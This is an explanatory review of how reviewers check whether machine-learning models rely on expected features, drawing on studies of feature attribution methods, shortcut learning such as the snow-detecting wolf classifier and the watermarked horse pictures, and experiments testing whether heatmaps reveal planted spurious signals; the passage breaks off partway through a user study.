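# Checking whether a model relies on the features people expect: spot-checks, confirmation bias and hidden variables

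## What does a reviewer do when checking a model's features?

A machine-learning model makes its predictions from features, which can be columns in a table, pixels in an image, words in a text or patterns inside the network itself. Nobody can directly read the rule that a large model learns from its training examples, so researchers have built *feature attribution* methods, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. Reviewers who must approve a model often use these scores to check whether the features marked as important are the ones that should matter according to domain knowledge. This is an *expectation check*, and it is called a *spot-check* when the reviewer examines only a small sample of cases or features.

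Checking a model's features is an established practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that feature attribution was the most common explanation technique, used mostly by engineers auditing a model before release. One company that explains credit-risk models for financial institutions has risk analysts check the attribution scores before launch to make sure the model uses the features a human would use for the same task. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's main features "and their medical relevance" among the things clinicians must know before they use it.

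### From a ranked list to a verdict

Suppose a hospital has a model that uses eight inputs, most of them typical of published models, to estimate an intensive-care patient's risk of dying within 28 days. The developers give a physician the inputs in order of importance: respiratory rate, age, blood urea nitrogen, bed number, systolic blood pressure, creatinine, warfarin prescription, platelet count. Six of these make sense to her; for instance, fast breathing and high urea are familiar signs of severe illness. She is unsure about warfarin, a blood thinner, because the prescription may only stand in for a heart condition missing from the inputs (a *hidden variable*). She cannot justify bed number at all. Perhaps the sickest patients get the beds nearest the nurses' station, in which case the predictions will go wrong when the ward moves its beds.

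Before a reviewer sees a model's feature attributions, someone has to choose which predictions to explain. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a procedure for picking a small set of representative predictions whose explanations overlap as little as possible. The developers then compute and sort the attributions, and may also edit the list. *Early mortality risk prediction in critically ill patients with liver cancer* (2026) set aside variables too close to the outcome, such as discharge destination, before naming the top predictors and judging the ranking clinically interpretable. This is reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the final list cannot tell whether such variables were removed from the model or only from the list.

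Reviewers usually compare a model's features with domain knowledge informally, but they can also quantify the comparison. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), clinicians were given rules that each described a group of children on ventilators, and they rated how likely each group was to manage without the breathing tube. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the success rate in the training data, then measured disagreement as the difference between the two ranks. They also divided this difference by the spread of the clinicians' ratings, so that a mismatch counted more when the clinicians agreed with each other.

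*Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusually careful check of a model that estimated the chance of death within 30 days for patients in Taiwan who had suffered a cardiac arrest in hospital. The check covered the diagnosis codes in the patients' insurance records. Eight physicians rated the records of 402 patients on a four-point scale, with two physicians rating each visit, and they didn't know how well the model performed or what had happened to the patients. The researchers collected the ratings this way partly because judgements made after the fact risk confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. They then used the ratings to rank each diagnosis by the share of high-risk records that contained it minus the share of low-risk records that did. The same five diagnoses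 (respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury) topped both the physicians' ranking and the model's. Urinary tract infection was sixth in the model's ranking but 365th in the physicians'.

At the end, the reviewer accepts the model, rejects it, or asks for more evidence about a particular entry. In published medical research, few studies reach this decision with outside experts. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (2025) cites a count in which 8% of studies had medical experts verify whether the explanations were plausible, 35% used only computational metrics, and 5% did both. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review of kidney-disease models, found no study in which clinicians had comprehensively validated the explanations.

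### Where the scores come from

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. The software makes many altered copies of the case (5,000 in one of their timing runs), each with a random selection of its parts switched off, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a simple linear formula *g* to the outputs, choosing the *g* that makes this sum smallest:

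$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f(z)* is the model's output on the altered copy *z*, *z'* is the list of parts still switched on, and the weight π shrinks as the copy gets further from the original case *x*. The formula's coefficients are the scores, and a cap on the number of features keeps the list of scores short enough to read. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

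SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a gain among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the gain. Say the average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only a patient's respiratory rate raises it to 18%, knowing only the urea level raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 30%. Respiratory rate adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 12. Urea adds 4 or 12 and scores 8. The two scores sum to 20, exactly the gap between the patient's risk and the average. For *d* features the general formula is

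$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the full set of features and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. With eight inputs there are 256 such sets, which a computer can manage. The number doubles with every further input, so in practice software approximates. It also has to put something in place of the "unknown" features, commonly values from other patients, and the scores depend on that choice.

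For images, the usual display is a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over the picture. In the simplest kind, software calculates how sensitive the model's output is to a tiny change in each pixel and colours the pixels with the highest sensitivity most strongly. A company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews used maps of this family on video of drivers, where it wanted to detect smiles and expected the mouth to stand out. The map shows only location, so if the mouth is highlighted, the reviewer still has to guess whether the lips, the teeth or a shadow made the difference.

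All three methods start from a single prediction, so their explanations are *local*. A *global* summary describes the whole model, for example by averaging the absolute SHAP scores over all patients, and it can differ considerably from the explanation for any one patient. *Interpretable machine learning for prognostic prediction in critically ill patients* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease, ranked blood urea nitrogen, age and systolic blood pressure highest overall. For one patient who died, with a predicted risk of 56%, respiratory rate and continuous dialysis contributed most to the prediction. Dialysis is not among the ten key features the researchers named for the whole group, so a physician who approved that list would not have considered it.

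### Faithful to the model, right for the task

The physician's verdict on the eight inputs depends on whether the ranking accurately describes the model and whether the top-ranked features are right for the task, and she is qualified to judge only the second.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of this difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model used. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Herman (2017) had already warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that users who misunderstand the problem can rate an explanation highly because it matches their own understanding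 rather than the model.

To check faithfulness, a reviewer has to test the model. A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output, so the developers could change only the bed numbers and see whether the predicted risks change. Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, used this type of test on one of their intensive-care models. They shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much performance dropped. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two related measures for explanations. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the prediction when the tester removes the top-ranked features, and *sufficiency* is the fall when the tester keeps only those features.

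These tests have problems too, because deleting part of an input can add information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which researchers blanked out squares in a photograph of a flatworm and the network classified the result as a crossword puzzle. Different tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this practical problem for auditors. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task and type of input. Even a crude test on the model provides some evidence about the first link, which the physician's opinion cannot do, however expert she is.

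The second link can fail when the model has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to the task. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. The company that filmed drivers also trained a detector for raised cheeks and found that it, like the smile detector, focused on the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The company considered this a fault, although it had accepted the same focus in the smile detector.

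Each link can hold or fail independently, which gives four situations, and the reviewer can go wrong in all of them.

| | Expected features | Unexpected features |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | The model does use sensible features in these cases. The reviewer wrongly concludes that its predictions are accurate, or that it works the same way in cases nobody looked at. | The model does use the odd feature. The reviewer wrongly rejects a useful signal, or blames the explanation method and lets a real shortcut through. |
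| Unfaithful explanation | The model uses something else. The reviewer wrongly approves it. | The model does not use the odd feature. The reviewer wrongly blames the model and may remove a harmless input, while whatever drives the predictions stays in place. |

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached it. Such explanations are easy to produce. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) reports that saliency maps from untrained, randomly initialised networks can look much like maps from trained ones.

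An unexpected feature is harder to deal with, because a reviewer can't decide whether to throw it out based on surprise alone. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The signal was real, but the predictions would fail if visiting habits changed, so a reviewer would be right to object. Lyu and colleagues found that the time since a patient's admission was highly relevant to their predictions of kidney injury. Although this feature does not measure the kidneys, they kept it and built separate models for different periods of the stay. This version performed best of those they tried.

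The reviewer can see which column of the table she is in, but she cannot directly see the row. A credit-risk company described by Bhatt and colleagues used Shapley values in its reviews and found that LIME's explanations did not fit human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues point out that LIME's random sampling may well be the cause. But a faithful account of a badly trained model would also clash with intuition, and a company that picks its explanation method by how well the results agree with its experts will tend to end up in the left-hand column whatever the model does.

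The finding about urinary tract infections in Chi and colleagues' study is ambiguous in the same way. Of the patients with that diagnosis, 23% also had pneumonia and 19% had acute respiratory failure, both more dangerous conditions. In their results, the researchers write that these other illnesses misled the SHAP analysis, which would make the explanation unfaithful. In their discussion, they suggest that the illnesses might have misled the machine learning itself, which would mean that the model does rely on the infection code. It would help to run the model again with the infection code deleted from the records and the pneumonia code left in, to see which interpretation is right.

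### The check as a written procedure

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present a fourteen-item checklist for software that supports clinical decisions in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They call it provisional until a wider group of experts has agreed on it. Two of the items compare the model's explanation with what clinicians expect. Under *domain relevance*, clinicians rate whether the main contributing factors pertain to the clinical task, on a four-point scale from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". Under *coherence*, they rate how well the explanation fits background knowledge, expert beliefs and clinical consensus, from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". Neither scale has a midpoint, so a rater who is unsure still has to choose a side.

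Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts, because expert reasoning varies. They also want developers to report how far the experts agree. They advise against adding the scores for different items into a total, except as a rough impression, and they set no general pass mark because the threshold depends on what the explanation is for. They recommend checking explanations for both the whole group of patients and individual patients. For tabular data, developers sum the importance scores over the whole group to judge relevance, and clinicians then review individual patients' explanations to judge coherence.

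Two further items assess questions separate from the experts' impression. *Correctness* is the fraction of explanations that match a ground truth, where one exists. For images, this means overlap with regions already known to be relevant, normally because people have identified them. A high score means that the heatmap and the experts agree about where the evidence lies, which is still closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to measure faithfulness for this reason. The checklist covers how stable the explanations are and whether different methods agree, but none of its fourteen items requires anyone to change a marked feature and observe the effect on the output.

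Under the *causal validity* item, developers discuss whether their method can capture causes. Brankovic and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP show correlations between features and outcomes, not causal relationships, so a feature can be rated highly relevant and still be a poor guide to treatment. Ratings can also conflict within a single review. In one example they give of a finding to report, a model's explanations agree with the ground truth only 40% of the time, but a domain expert considers the main contributors clinically relevant. The checklist doesn't specify which of these results should take priority.

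## Which faults has the check caught, and how much did the explanation contribute?

The case for expectation checks rests largely on a few classifiers that predicted well for the wrong reason, which went unnoticed until someone looked at an explanation. People most often cite one that told wolves from huskies by the snow and one that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Both had the fault, but it is less clear how much the explanations helped people find it. A 2026 experiment with cats and dogs gives reason to doubt the usual account of the horse classifier.

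### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a simple, bad wolf classifier on 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They therefore knew what the fault was before anyone saw an explanation.

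Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The other two mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

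| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but this design can't show by how much. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without the explanations, and repeating a question straight after highlighting the snow hints at the answer. The researchers had also included two very revealing mistakes among the ten predictions. Twelve students suspected the snow from these pictures alone, although all twelve had other guesses too.

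A less famous experiment in the same paper has a better outcome measure, one that the participants' opinions could not influence. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who went by the held-out posts would have chosen the version that did worse on the web pages. Online workers who compared explanations of both versions were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. In a follow-up, other workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to the subject, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier did much better on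 the web pages, which the workers did not know about.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, returned to the wolf example with a stricter measure. They trained a similar network on similarly biased photographs and asked people to predict its answers, whether or not they trusted it. Each of the 242 participants completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures together with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without any explanation. The network was wrong on half of the examples, so a participant who simply named the animal would do badly.

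During the study phase, some participants saw only the pictures and the answers. Others also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, which the researchers computed without using the network at all. By the last session, participants without explanations predicted 62.9% of the network's answers and the control group 61.4%. Three methods were significantly better than no explanation:

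- Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's later layers, reached 84.1%.
- Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output, reached 78.1%.
- SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity maps over noisy copies of the picture, reached 78.0%.

The gain of about 20 points with Grad-CAM is the best evidence that explanations helped in the wolf case. The control group also had coloured maps to look at, so extra attention to the pictures can't account for the gain. The other three methods produced no significant improvement, though one of them, the plain saliency map, was among the most useful when Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with leaves from two plant families.

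None of the six methods helped people predict how a network would tell kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heatmap shows only location, which helps little when the highlighted parts of the two animals look alike. Snow is much easier to identify from a heatmap, because it fills a separate part of the picture and looks nothing like grass. The wolf experiments therefore show that people can recognise an obvious shortcut like this when the explanation highlights it. The participants also had good reason to look for something odd, which made their task easier than a blinded review.

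### The photographer's tag on the horses

The fault in the horse classifier arose by accident from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. A research group based mainly in Berlin studied two classifiers on these photographs. One was a *Fisher vector* classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches, pools them over the whole picture and over fixed parts of it, and applies a linear formula. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on a much larger collection. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%, so nobody could tell from these scores that they worked differently.

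The group explained both classifiers with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). The software starts with the model's output and divides it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a score. If unit *i* contributes an amount *z*<sub>ij</sub> to unit *j* in the next layer, and unit *j* has relevance *R*<sub>j</sub>, then unit *i* receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

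For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) adapted LRP to Fisher vectors to find out how much such classifiers use the background. They first checked the heatmaps by adding noise to regions of a picture in order of their scores. The output fell faster than when they chose regions at random, so the maps had some connection to the model. This is a weak test, however, because a map of whatever is eye-catching might also pass it. They found that the classifier recognised boats mostly by the water below them.

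*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made the horse example famous. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) On some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap was hottest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was hottest in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them in almost a decade. The Fisher vector design makes this shortcut easy to learn because the classifier keeps separate statistics for each part of the picture and the tag is always near the bottom.

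Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures, which showed directly that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The neural network's output hardly changed, which suggests that the retouching itself had not spoiled the picture. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but changed its answer to "horse" when they added the tag.

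The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, because four out of five horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from horse shows, and their heatmaps marked hurdles as decisive. The researchers also tested the boat shortcut with a picture of a shipwreck on land, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the tags would probably still be unknown without methods like LRP. But when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object, they missed that their neural network was using the artificial padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. They found this only by clustering the heatmaps.

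### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In the usual telling of the horse story, the heatmap highlighted the tag because the classifier relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested another explanation, that a heatmap might highlight a watermark because it is bright and has sharp edges, whatever the model has learned. They call this *salience*.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the *confounded* version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the *balanced* version, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on pictures from all three versions.

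They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

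The networks with confounded training lost 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had learned the shortcut. The watermark made almost no difference to the networks with balanced training, which had learned to handle it. An attribution method that shows what a model has learned should give clearly different results for these two groups.

Clark and colleagues applied five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. For every test picture, with and without the watermark, they calculated the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area divided by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that it received roughly a quarter of all the importance. For comparison, they also used a standard edge-detection filter, which responds to sharp changes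 in brightness and does not involve the network at all. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
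| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation (R²) in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. This small difference was consistently in the expected direction, but a reviewer could not see it in a heatmap. The highest ratios came from networks trained without any watermarks, which could not have learned the watermark as a shortcut.

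The heatmaps also failed to show that the absence of the watermark mattered. In the confounded collection, an empty space at the top of the picture was evidence for "cat", just as the watermark was evidence for "dog". But on pictures without the watermark, the ratio for this area stayed close to 1, as if the area were ordinary background.

Clark and colleagues next reversed how the computer stores brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures did not change, and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was there than when it was missing. The LRP formula may explain this. It normally multiplies a pixel's stored value by a weight to get the pixel's contribution *z*, so a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing, and whether black or white is zero is only a convention.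 This can't be the whole explanation, since LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still gave the watermark more importance.

A second study trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, with the brightness of the whole picture as the shortcut. Performance fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer predicted the category. Four of the five explanation methods still gave brightness importance based mainly on how bright the test picture was. Only Deconvolution behaved roughly as hoped, giving brightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures only if it had been a shortcut in training.

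### What the finding means for the earlier cases

One objection to this experiment is that it compares importance with what was useful in training, not with what the networks relied on. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training did somewhat worse on pictures that had one (87.1 on balanced pictures against 89.8 on clean ones), so the watermark affected their outputs and its high importance could be partly faithful. The objection is much weaker for the other two groups. The watermark badly misled the networks trained on confounded pictures and hardly affected the accuracy of those trained on balanced ones, yet the two groups' ratios were nearly the same. The balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels only to cancel it out, as a suppressor, but even then a reviewer who reported a shortcut would be wrong.

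Clark and colleagues also used the absolute values of the scores, which don't show whether a feature counted for or against an answer. A reviewer who saw that the watermark counted towards "dog" would have more information. They tested ordinary convolutional networks with default settings for the explanation methods, which they acknowledge as a limit. They did not test a Fisher vector classifier, or LIME, Grad-CAM or occlusion as explanation methods. LIME and occlusion change the picture and run the model again, so there is less reason to expect them to highlight something the model ignores. Integrated Gradients is the only method that appears in both this experiment and Colin and colleagues' wolf study, where it did not significantly help.

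The wolf case therefore holds up fairly well. The researchers knew about the shortcut independently of any explanation. Colin and colleagues also gave a control group maps that showed only what stands out in an image, and these maps did not help.

The horse classifier's shortcut was real too, but the edited pictures are the main evidence for it. The hot corner alone would have been weak evidence, because the cat and dog experiment found almost equally hot watermarks in models that had no such shortcut. The neural network's map gives the heatmap some support, because it was hottest on the horse and rider in the same kind of picture, which would be surprising if maps only showed what stands out. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, and Clark and colleagues found that two variants of LRP can respond in opposite ways to the same watermark. The difference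 between the maps could therefore come from the classifiers, the rules or both.

The heatmap was still useful because it made the researchers look at a corner that everyone had ignored for years. An edge filter might have done the same. The count of tagged photographs then showed that the shortcut was available, and the edits showed that the classifier used it.

No published reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared by October 2026, but two papers from that month address closely related questions. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the researchers train a series of classifiers, adding a coloured block, with one colour per class, to 0% of the training pictures for the first classifier, 10% for the next, and so on up to 100%. As the block becomes more common, the classifiers rely more on it and less on the real content, and a good attribution method should show the importance of the real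 content falling at the same rate. This test is more informative than comparing a model that has a shortcut with one that doesn't, because it checks whether the attribution scores follow the *amount* of reliance.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar problem with features inside a network. The researchers compared SHAP scores with the effects of changing the features directly. Scores for individual inputs seemed better at showing which features were important, but this reflected how active the features were, not a better ranking of their effects, much as the heatmaps reflected pixel brightness. Agreement between attribution methods did not indicate agreement with the measured effects, so getting the same answer from several methods gives a reviewer little assurance. The scores also did far better than chance at locating sentiment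 the researchers had inserted, but failed to locate sentiment they had deleted. Similarly, the heatmaps for the cat pictures did not show that the watermark was missing.

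## Can reviewers find a fault they have not been told to look for?

The participants in the wolf experiments had good reason to suspect a fault, but someone who has to approve a model for a hospital usually doesn't know whether it has one. Some medical authors expect the heatmap to reveal the fault anyway. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review article, Grad-CAM will expose a model that has learned to use background texture "before the model goes near a patient". Two experiments, one with 200 members of the public and machine-learning specialists and one with 457 clinicians, tested whether people can use explanations this way without a hint, and found that they mostly could not.

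### Models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, begin with an engineer who receives a finished model for grading knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To study this situation, they built models with known faults for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and identifying a dog's breed.

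They then added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single category: a small text tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. For instance, only hand X-rays in the pre-puberty category had the tag, so a network could learn to identify that category from the tag instead of the bones.

A network trained on such pictures might still ignore the tag. Adebayo and colleagues checked this with a *spurious score*. They took pictures that had no tag and that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and counted how often the network changed its answer to pre-puberty:

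$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\bigr)$$

If 90 out of 100 such X-rays switch, the score is 0.90. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every category. This tests reliance directly because only the tag changes. The wide gap between the two cut-offs made the explanation methods' task easier, since the faulty models depended on the shortcut almost completely.

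### What the heatmaps could show

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain saliency map, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the saliency map that passes only positive signals back through the network. They compared heatmaps with an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their three measures correspond to three situations a reviewer could be in:

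- **Known signal.** The reviewer suspects the tag and looks at a tagged picture. The measure compares the faulty model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, so a high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** The reviewer doesn't suspect the tag and looks at ordinary pictures without it. The measure compares the faulty model's heatmap with a normal model's heatmap of the same picture. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal.
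- **False alarm.** The picture has a tag but the model is normal. The measure compares its heatmap with the faulty model's heatmap, and a variant compares it with the ideal one. High values are bad, because the reviewer would accuse a normal model.

These are some of the values for the tag:

| Measure | Hand, saliency map | Hand, Guided Backprop | Dogs, saliency map | Dogs, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
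| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (against the faulty model's map) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| False alarm (against the ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it and the picture contained it. They did much worse with the blurred background. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal values for blur were between 0.13 and 0.21, so even a reviewer who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from the heatmaps.

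The false alarms are more worrying. On the dog pictures, the normal model's saliency map resembled the ideal "only the tag matters" map slightly more than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). This agrees with Clark and colleagues' watermark results, but it is harder to argue here that the normal models really responded to the tag, because adding it rarely moved their answers to the tagged category. Guided Backprop had the highest values on nearly every measure, whether high values were good or bad, as one would expect from a method that mostly redraws the outlines in the picture.

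Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a signal the reviewer doesn't already know about. Their numbers for the plain saliency map support this less clearly than their conclusion suggests. A similarity score of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the faulty model's heatmaps did look different from the normal model's. But a reviewer rarely has a normal copy of the model to compare with, and a different heatmap may not look suspicious. It would also help to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are when the models start from different random values.

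A simpler reason to accept the conclusion is that a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. To find the tag, the reviewer has to come across a tagged picture, and the software has to explain the score for the category that the tag stands for. A reviewer who doesn't already suspect the tag can't deliberately arrange these conditions and has to rely on luck.

### Asking about the right concept

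A different type of explanation lets the reviewer name the feature in words. *TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors, starts with a collection of example pictures that contain a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. The software trains a simple linear classifier to separate these from other pictures, using the activity in one of the network's hidden layers. The classifier's weights form a vector *v* that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The software then calculates

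$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

where *a* is the layer's activity for a given picture and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the network's score for category *k*. If *S* is positive, pushing the activity towards "tag" raises the score for that category.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used the parts a radiologist would inspect as concepts: the finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. When they added the tag or the stripes as a further concept, TCAV revealed the faulty models. When they left the planted signal out, the scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it is a problem for expectation checks, because a radiologist who asked only whether the model uses the wrist and finger joints would have had little reason to prefer a normal model to a faulty one.

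To get around this, Adebayo and colleagues tried letting software propose the concepts, using a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Methods in this field commonly depend on a prior suspicion. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that techniques for detecting bias often investigate a single type, which must be known beforehand.

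The last type of explanation they tested ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a faulty model's list contained more tagged pictures, which again helps only a reviewer who chooses a tagged X-ray. People sometimes judge these lists by how many of the top pictures belong to the same category as the case. The shortcut made the faulty models look better on this measure, because the tag and the category always occurred together.

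### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

These comparisons involve no human reviewers, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 participants and models that identify dog breeds. Of the participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject; about half had trained a model before. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and told only one that the model might rely on a shortcut. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

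| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about shortcuts gave the faulty model a 4 without an explanation and a 3 with any of the three explanations. The explanations made them less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The training pictures seem only to have made people more cautious in general, since the normal model also got a 3.

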